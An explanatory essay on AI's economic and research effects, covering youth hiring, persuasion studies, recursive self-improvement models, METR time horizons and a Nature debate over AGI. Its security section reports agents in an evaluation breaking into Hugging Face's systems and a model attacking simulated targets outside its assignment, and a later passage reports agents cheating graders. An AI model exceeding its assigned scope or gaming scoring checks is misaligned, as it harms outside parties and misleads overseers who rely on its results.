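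Canadian figures suggest that AI is not the main cause of the decline in youth hiring. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that between 2022 and 2026, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily take over. The hiring rate for coding-heavy jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when firms may have overhired.

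AI may well have reduced junior hiring in some American occupations, but the evidence doesn't establish it, and nobody has found large job losses across a whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers did better in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. Critics who think AI models mostly recombine text might have predicted the same pattern, so their view is compatible with a large effect on young workers.

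### Security, persuasion and biology

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

The UK government's AI Security Institute studies such behaviour in simulations. The Next Web described one result in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Because the targets were simulated and the safeguards were off, these figures don't show how often the released product would do real damage. The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence of such damage, although a single incident is weak evidence of how common it is.

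Persuasion experiments can measure a real effect more directly, because the person reading the messages is the one whose behaviour matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament, even when the experts had chosen the issue and researched it beforehand. In the final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

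The advantage seems to come from how quickly AI can supply information. When the researchers limited an AI to human speeds and message lengths, coached experts could match it. A system might have this advantage just by retrieving relevant facts quickly, so evidence that it doesn't reason wouldn't be grounds to expect smaller donations. However, the canvassers had to work in text and might do better in person.

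In biology, language models have outperformed experts on several benchmarks of knowledge and laboratory problem-solving without clearly improving what novices can do. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to see whether such models help novices with practical laboratory work, and found no significant difference. Novices may not know what to ask, or may be unable to carry out good advice with real equipment.

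This result does not prove that the models gave no help. In a hypothetical trial with 75 people in each group, if eight succeeded with AI and five without it, the success rate would be 60% higher with AI, but chance could easily produce that difference. The actual trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones might do better. Even if someone settled the dispute about reasoning by proving that those models reasoned perfectly, the novices' results in the trial would be no better.

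### Trust in displayed reasoning

Imitated reasoning can itself cause harm if its fluent steps persuade people to accept a wrong answer. In a 2021 study of AI explanations, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

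Mark Steyvers and colleagues found a similar problem with language models in a study published in 2025. People who read a model's answers and estimated how likely each one was to be correct generally overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both studies used systems older than today's reasoning models and showed people explanations instead of raw chains of thought. But reasoning models also give people long, orderly text, so people seem likely to make the same mistake with them.

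People may also fail to check AI's work even when they haven't read any reasoning from it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects and found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had made with AI received no outside review or comment. Some of those changes may have been too trivial to need review, and the figure doesn't show whether persuasive explanations contributed to the lack of it.

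Proof that the displayed steps are imitation could reduce this harm if people heard about it and believed it. Readers who no longer took a tidy argument as a sign of accuracy would have more reason to check the answer, though checking would take up some of the time that AI had saved.

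## Whether skill at AI research shortens timelines

When AI helps programmers at an AI company, they may build a better AI system, which can then help them more. AI that only imitates reasoning could therefore bring stronger AI sooner if it is good at the work AI companies do, even if it is poor at law, management and plumbing.

Much of the work in AI research suits existing AI systems. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes this research as labour-intensive and painstaking, with researchers adjusting settings, running thousands of tests and comparing the outputs of different models. Nearly all of this happens on computers, and software can check some of the results.

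In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. A faster run counts even if the programmer didn't understand why a change would work and only tried it because it had worked elsewhere. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements have made the training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4.4% each. Research on the largest models is harder to check, because a change that speeds up a small model may not speed up a large one, and no company can afford to test every idea at full size.

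### The steps of the loop

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes three loops, of which the best known runs through algorithms, the methods for training and running models. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. A company trains a model that is good at coding and at running experiments.
2. It sets many copies of the model to work on AI research.
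3. The copies propose better algorithms, and tests or people reject the ones that don't work.
4. The company uses the better algorithms to train a more capable model on the same chips.
5. The new model does more or better research than the old one, and the company starts again.

According to 80,000 Hours, other feedback loops could also transform society without superintelligence, but over five to 20 years instead of a few months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data.

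People often call this process recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what qualifies. In a note for METR, two of the economists who wrote that paper write that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development. Others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that improves itself without human help.

AI can shorten timelines without meeting either of the stricter definitions. If people would need ten years to do the research for some future system, AI that made the whole process 1.5 times as fast, and never improved, would bring the system forward by more than three years. The loop matters for forecasts that progress will keep getting faster.

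### Speeding up part of the work

Suppose that a research project would take people 100 days. AI takes over 80 days' worth of the work and does it ten times as fast, so that part now takes eight days. The other 20 days stay as they were. The project takes 28 days in all, so the speed-up is

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6.

Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so AI can speed it up at most fivefold. This limit is called Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into it as Claude wrote more code and human review became the constraint.

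The 80% in this calculation is a share of the project's total time, not of its code. If writing code takes up 30% of a project's time, and AI does 80% of that writing ten times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.3 times as fast.

Experiments also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to final training of its models. If AI helps researchers produce ten times as many ideas, but their company has chips for only twice as many experiments, most ideas will go untested.

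A lack of genuine reasoning, in the sense of transfer, could slow the loop. A system that finds improvements mainly by trial and error needs a lot of chips to run experiments, many of which it could skip if it could predict how an unfamiliar idea would turn out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly divides the making of a new model into engineering and research, and AI could get much better at engineering without getting much better at research.

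### Whether each improvement speeds up the next

Economists have a standard formula for the pace of research. If A is the level of a technology and R is the amount of research effort, then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β,

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times as much effort only doubles the pace, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once A has doubled.

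For most technologies, people supply the effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more of it. AI might be different because it can supply the effort itself. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of its algorithms lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. R is then proportional to A, and the formula becomes

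growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β).

Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. With a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.4, growth speeds up by about 7% each time A doubles. With a β of 0.6, it slows by about 7% each time, although A continues to rise. If λ and β are equal, the growth rate is constant.

Researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from past growth. As long as technology grows at a steady rate, the extra effort must be just enough to offset the growing difficulty, so

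λ / β = ln(yearly growth factor of A) / ln(yearly growth factor of R).

For AI, Cunningham and colleagues define A as algorithmic efficiency. If A triples, developers need a third of the computing power to train a model to the same standard. They assume that efficiency and research effort, which includes people and chips, have each roughly tripled every year. The ratio of the two growth rates is then 1, exactly on the border. But they also list other estimates of efficiency growth, and the ratio depends heavily on which one is right.

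| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth in efficiency | λ/β if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All of training, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All of training, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. The upper rows of the table give some reason to doubt this argument, while the lower rows support it.

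AI doesn't yet do all the research, so doubling A does not double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much each gain in AI's ability adds to that effort. They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which tripling efficiency adds about seven points. With a ratio of 1, research effort would also have to triple over those seven points to keep the growth rate steady. This requires a gain of roughly 15% per point, or slightly more with compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this measure it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

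The best available estimate is lower. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear advantage in early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was current. They spread the fourfold gain over the 16 points by which Opus 4.8 exceeds that model. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point added about 9% to productivity. At that rate, a tripling of efficiency would multiply research effort by only about 1.9. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-accelerating.

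The 9% is probably too high as an average. People tend to overrate how much AI helps them, as METR found in its first trial with programmers. METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points comes to only about 4% per point. A faster engineer also doesn't speed up the chips, so total research effort grows by less than the engineer's own output.

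But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If productivity had grown only from 1 to 1.1 over the first eight points and from 1.1 to 4 over the last eight, the recent gain would be more than 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing. In the METR note, the two economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

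The threshold also assumes that the number of staff and chips stays the same, but companies keep adding both. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can speed up even as each improvement takes more work. If one model needs 1,000 hours to find an improvement and its successor needs 1,100 to find the next one of the same size, a company that now has twice as many copies working in parallel might still finish in 550 hours. This would shorten timelines, though *From Grind to Grasp* would not count it as recursive self-improvement, which it defines as a series of systems that each help to make the next one better at producing further improvements.

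More chips might also be necessary to benefit from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which A is the quality of the algorithms, T is the computing power for training, and ability is the smaller of the two multiplied by T. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A from 100 to 200 adds nothing without more chips to increase T. The real relationship is probably less severe, but researchers have found that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs more than small ones. If that continues, AI researchers without new chips would achieve less than expected from the historical data.

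### What AI companies have measured

Anthropic has built an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

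To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader rated the level of automation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model that misjudges its own contribution could therefore distort the result. However, a steady bias would affect the measured level more than the rise, and the rise from under 1% to 26% is large.

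Anthropic has nevertheless found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress, which is compatible with the index. If Claude made 26% of the work ten times as fast and another 64% 1.3 times as fast, with no effect on the remaining 10%, the work as a whole would go about 1.6 times as fast. These speeds are invented, but the example shows that AI can take part in nearly all of a company's research without doubling its pace.

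OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and announced that month that it had succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

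When the agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. This is a serious obstacle for a company that wants to remove people from the process, but a smaller one for a company that wants to save their time. A researcher who spends half an hour correcting an agent on a six-hour task still saves five and a half hours, but one who has to watch the agent all day in case something goes wrong saves very little.

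OpenAI also reports that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, at several levels of difficulty. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), instead interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Whether success rates rose may depend on which tasks are counted. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so its sample may favour work that is easy to check, which is probably where the agents do best.

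People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. OpenAI has a more ambitious goal for March 2028, an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gives a chance of over 60% that AI will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

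Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research. Still, the results fit what OpenAI reports from its own staff, that agents can build and run an experiment but people still have to judge its value.

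Cunningham and colleagues mention one sign that AI's judgement is improving. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions about what to do next with Claude's. The 2025 Claude models made the better decision 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. But choosing the next step in a project someone else has defined is easier than choosing the project, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

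In a test run outside the AI companies, METR gave six models a budget of up to $10,000 to improve on the March 2026 record in the NanoGPT speedrun. According to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% speedup, so a person with the same budget might manage about 4%. People spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

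The models may have done poorly because people had already found the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can only reach the low ones. In an untouched orchard, the robot fills baskets quickly and then stops, so a company that judges it by its first morning will expect far too much from the rest of the week. However, a taller robot can reach apples that the previous one could not, so each new model may bring a burst of progress even if none can find every improvement.

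### The Goodhart Singularity

Even if the feedback loop of AI improving AI works well, it might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. AI could therefore become extremely good at programming, mathematics and other work that computers can check, while its management advice hardly improves.

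Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, and doesn't consider superintelligence impossible. But he denies that automated research in an isolated data centre would quickly lead to superintelligence in every domain. He expects such a system to improve its benchmark scores without improving as much at anything else, which is why the title refers to Goodhart's law.

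Reed's premise is that nobody gets good at most things without practice. He thinks AI models acquire skills one at a time, from the tasks they practise, rather than drawing on a single growing general intelligence. He says that at Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI models, one engineer spends a week on each exercise to fix one observed failure. He suggests that AI companies wouldn't need to buy exercises like these if skill in AI research carried over to everything else.

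This premise is probably too strong. Huan and colleagues found that models trained on mathematics with rewards for correct answers also improved at other subjects. Models have also solved previously unsolved mathematical problems. But those subjects have checkable answers, unlike much of the work Reed has in mind, such as running a large company or designing drones for a war.

Reed's next premise is that AI companies lack the data to train models to do such work. The web contains a great deal of writing about most jobs, but few records of people doing them. His example is the card game Dominion. Players have published plenty of strategy advice, and a model can learn from it to write more. But advice that reads well doesn't necessarily help anyone win. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, since the code people put online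 is the work itself. AI companies also use their own coding tools every day, so they can see where the tools fail.

Reed concludes from these premises that AI companies will have to get the missing data by deploying their models throughout the economy, which takes time. He considers three ways automated researchers might avoid this.

### Learning from less, from simulations or on the job

One way is to make models learn more from each example. People can learn a new board game in an evening, while AI models often need an enormous number of attempts, so there seems to be plenty of room for improvement. Reed replies that using data better doesn't help where there is no data. He also doubts that researchers have made much progress on this, because many apparent advances in algorithms came from better data.

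Reed's reply is right if there is no data at all, but there is usually some. Suppose a company is training a model to negotiate leases and pays $500 for each realistic practice negotiation with an expert. Training would cost $500 million if the model needed a million negotiations, but only $50,000 if it needed 100. A model that needed 100 would still have to practise with people, as he says, but it could finish within weeks.

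Automated researchers could also build simulations. Simulation worked for AlphaZero because the rules of chess fully determine who has won. Reed argues that for most work, nobody in the data centre could tell whether a simulation was accurate. He cites a METR study in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed tests. If programmers can't write a test that captures what other programmers want, an AI system will have trouble writing one that captures what makes a restaurant good.

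Reed also has a more speculative objection, which he calls "Hayekian" after the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point first. Some of the information a simulator would need doesn't exist until people act. Customers may not know what they would pay for a new product until they see it in a shop, so even a perfectly intelligent simulator would have nothing to copy. Reed spends weeks planning for each game of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours, but his plans have usually failed within minutes because the other players do things he didn't expect.

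Even if this argument rules out perfect simulations, imperfect ones may still be useful. Flight simulators don't reproduce every gust of wind, but pilots who practise in them need fewer hours in the air. Similarly, a model that had negotiated with a million imperfectly simulated landlords might need less practice with real ones. It might instead learn tricks that work only on simulated landlords, and the company wouldn't know which had happened until it tried the model on real ones.

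The third possibility is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while it works, as a new employee gets to know a company's customers. If automated researchers could invent a method that let a model do this better than people, the model could be deployed without most of the skills it needed and learn them quickly. Reed doubts that they could develop the method in isolation, because they would need a varied set of real problems to test whether one way of learning is better than another. He thinks evolution had such problems when it produced human learning.

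Reed's case seems weakest here. Researchers can compare two ways of learning without testing them on every problem in the economy. They can withhold whole categories of games, programs and historical records, and see which method learns them faster, much as Chollet's definition of intelligence recommends. A method that learns faster in 50 very different categories might still fail at running a restaurant, but researchers would have some reason to expect it to succeed. The experiment on varied training that would help explain recent benchmark gains would also help here, because it would show whether practice on many kinds of problem makes a model better at new kinds.

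AI companies are also less isolated than Reed assumes, since many businesses already use their models and some may agree to share the data. Reed mentions that an AI company could also take over whole industries itself, although this would be slow and expensive. If he is right about the need for practice, the delay will depend on how quickly each kind of work produces results to learn from. A million copies of a model selling shoes online could find out within a day which descriptions make people buy, while the same number managing pension funds might wait 30 years to find out whose customers could afford to retire.

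## Inferring superintelligence from trend lines

Nobody knows how fast automated research would go in each field, so many forecasters extend a trend instead. They measure successive models on one scale, draw a line through the results and read off the date when the line reaches a chosen level. The most influential scale is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, 50% in the headline version. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

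### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can mark the results. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one programmer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. AI agents then attempt the same task several times.

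For each model, METR fits a logistic curve,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of completing it. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how much success falls each time tasks double in length. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. On a curve through those two points, the model has about a 40% chance at a task twice as long as its 50% horizon.

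The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date, on an axis where every doubling takes up the same space, so that exponential growth appears as a straight line. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is about 7.5 doublings in 35 months.

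An agent with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% success rate on tasks that take people two hours, though agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. That rate is an average, and the chance of success varies widely from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

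### From a line to a date

In May 2026, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested in March, a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours. Getting from one to the other takes

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings.

Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recently about every four months. If they keep doubling every four months, they would reach a working month after 14 months, in May 2027. At seven months per doubling, that would take 24 months, until March 2028. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take seven doublings in total, which would happen by July 2028 at the faster rate or April 2030 at the slower one.

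*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's line to the same milestones, and presents the resulting dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast. The calculation assumes that:

- the 16-hour starting point is right;
- the doubling time stays the same, whatever happens to spending, chips and data;
- human time remains a good guide to difficulty on tasks much longer than those METR has used;
- success half the time is enough;
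- software tasks can stand in for whatever other work the forecast is about.

METR's update of the chart on 20 November 2026 includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and say in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now 3.6 months.

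The rise from 16 hours to 40 is 1.3 doublings, and Astra came out about six months after METR tested Mythos Preview, so this pace is close to the four-month line. But 16 hours was only METR's lower bound for Mythos Preview. If its true horizon was 25 hours, the rise to 40 was about 0.7 doublings.

### Few long tasks, a low bar and cheating

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Those endpoints are 3.7 doublings apart, so at four months per doubling, uncertainty about the starting point alone moves every later date projected from the trend by up to 15 months. Lee reports that METR's David Rein insisted that people should take the warning about an "extremely noisy" measurement literally.

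The human times are also rough. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Each task typically had about four human attempts, and for 29% of the tasks METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the human sample "exceedingly small" and biased towards METR's peers.

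Nguyen and Fithian also replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and log human time with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so tasks across that range were about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But METR's tasks at the time went up to only about 30 hours, and they see no prior reason for longer ones to follow the same relation. Models will get through the range from a week to a month quickly if the curve goes flat again there, but will stall if it gets steeper.

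Marcus objects to the 50% bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after the Mythos result. He argues that the main problem with these systems is reliability, which a graph of 50% success doesn't address. Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons show how much the bar matters. If the same logistic curve held at higher success rates, its 95% horizon would be about two minutes and its 99% horizon about seven seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

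METR replies that its time horizons at 50% and 80% success have grown at similar rates. Requiring a higher success rate would then delay the projected dates without changing the growth rate. Opus 4.5's two horizons are 3.4 doublings apart, which is 14 months of growth at the recent pace.

Cheating is harder to correct for. Some agents satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored such attempts. At four months per doubling, the model's successors would reach a working month in 16 months by the first estimate and in five by the second. By the third, GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed it. METR did not consider these figures robust.

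### The case for extending the line

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that anyone who believes in "straight lines on a graph" can expect AGI by 2027. He extrapolated from computing power and algorithmic efficiency, each of which had roughly tripled every year. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright secondary-school pupil, and expected another jump of that size by 2027.

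The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, relies on METR's chart and calls it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted by Witkin. Ordinary benchmarks saturate within a year or two, so none of them can show a long-term trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts easy and hard tests on the same scale. The article also denies that METR's study implied AGI within five years.

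The trend has also lasted through large changes in how companies build AI. It began before chatbots and continued when developers turned to reasoning models. METR found that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it sees no sign yet of growth levelling off. Anyone who expected the trend to end soon during those years would have been wrong, so someone who expects it to end next year needs a reason that did not apply before.

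Exponential growth also makes many objections less important. If real work is 30 times harder for AI than METR's tasks, AI's performance on real work would lag its test performance by five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. This holds only if the horizon for real work is doubling at a similar rate.

### Whether real work follows the same line

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that METR's chart overstates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete at work. From figures published by Google and OpenAI, he estimates that agents inside the companies succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes human testers,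 who work without much background knowledge. An expert might be up to ten times faster, but that wouldn't account for the whole gap. Naam adds that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's trend line would predict.

OpenAI's November update gives success rates at two task lengths. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Placing these results at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, and drawing a logistic curve through them gives rough horizons for the two months:

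| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. That would explain how METR's trend and Naam's complaint can both be right. Agents became able to do many more long tasks but still failed at some short ones. If both rates continued, agents at OpenAI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029 and 80% of the time in about 2041, so the choice of success rate changes the forecast by more than a decade. Neither date is very reliable, because the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data and OpenAI's staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

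OpenAI's agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

For its update, METR tested models on work that depends on judgement. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and that none of them, including the two with the highest scores on its Capabilities Index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

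Nobody has measured the horizon for such work long enough to tell whether it is growing. METR has found exponential growth in several other fields, with very different horizons. But Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies, one on understanding videos and one on a broad range of paid work, in which the time a task takes people poorly predicted whether AI could do it. If human time doesn't predict AI's success in a field, a horizon there means little, and a trend line drawn through several such horizons is even less meaningful.

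### What the axis can't show

Even a perfect trend line wouldn't give a date for superintelligence, because no task length corresponds to superintelligence. The axis measures how long a task takes a competent professional, and some tasks are long because they contain many ordinary steps. An AI system that could translate a company's entire software into another programming language might have a time horizon of several years without doing anything the best programmers couldn't do.

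Other tasks can't be placed on the axis. In late November 2026, thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The result will be extraordinary if mathematicians confirm the proof, but nobody can say how long it would take a person, because no person had managed it. Superintelligence by definition requires work that exceeds the best humans, and METR can't time people doing such work.

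Lewis (2026) objects more broadly, in *General capability*, that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of ability, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. A higher score usually means that a model is better, but doesn't show how much better. Plotting time horizons in hours shows an explosion, while plotting their logarithms shows steady progress, and the data don't favour either chart as a picture of ability. This is a problem for claims that AI is "accelerating towards superintelligence", but not for forecasts of when AI will complete a particular kind of task, which don't require a unit of ability that stays the same.

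Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project use the trend line to estimate when AI could automate AI research, and then expect a feedback loop in that research to lead to superintelligence. Their forecast requires that AI can complete long research tasks, that the loop speeds up as it runs, and that the resulting skills extend to tasks the loop can't check. METR's chart is relevant only to the first condition. A METR investigation of Anthropic gives some new support to the second. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

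### The exchange in Nature

Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in a 2026 essay in Nature that present AI systems are already AGI, a landmark on the way to superintelligence. They count a system as generally intelligent if its abilities are broad and deep enough. They think it unfair to require a machine to be perfect or expert in every subject, since nobody requires this of a person before calling them intelligent. They also don't require a machine to think as people do. Their evidence includes success in the Turing test.

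It is reasonable to infer a stranger's intelligence from what they say and do over a wide range of subjects, because we have no access to the mechanisms behind their behavior. Language models now do well over a wider range than any one person, and some have solved open problems in mathematics.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that this redefines AGI. They prefer the older idea of robust competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and argue that ever better "statistical approximation" is not general intelligence. They mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by using conversational tricks on non-expert judges. They also describe pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, even among photographs they had never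 seen. This didn't show that the pigeons could reason flexibly about anything else.

In one experiment they cite, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, so a reader who saw only the ratings would have missed a difference in how they handled thin or mixed evidence. People tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings.

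The experiment is good evidence that matching answers can hide an important difference. It doesn't support the claim that we can learn nothing from behaviour about the process behind it, because the researchers found the difference by observing behaviour in harder cases. "Statistical approximation" describes how developers make these systems, but it doesn't imply a limit on how good the approximation can get. Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a stronger argument when they ask for evidence of flexibility outside benchmarks. Chen and colleagues' definition also requires that evidence if breadth is to mean more than a long list of tests.

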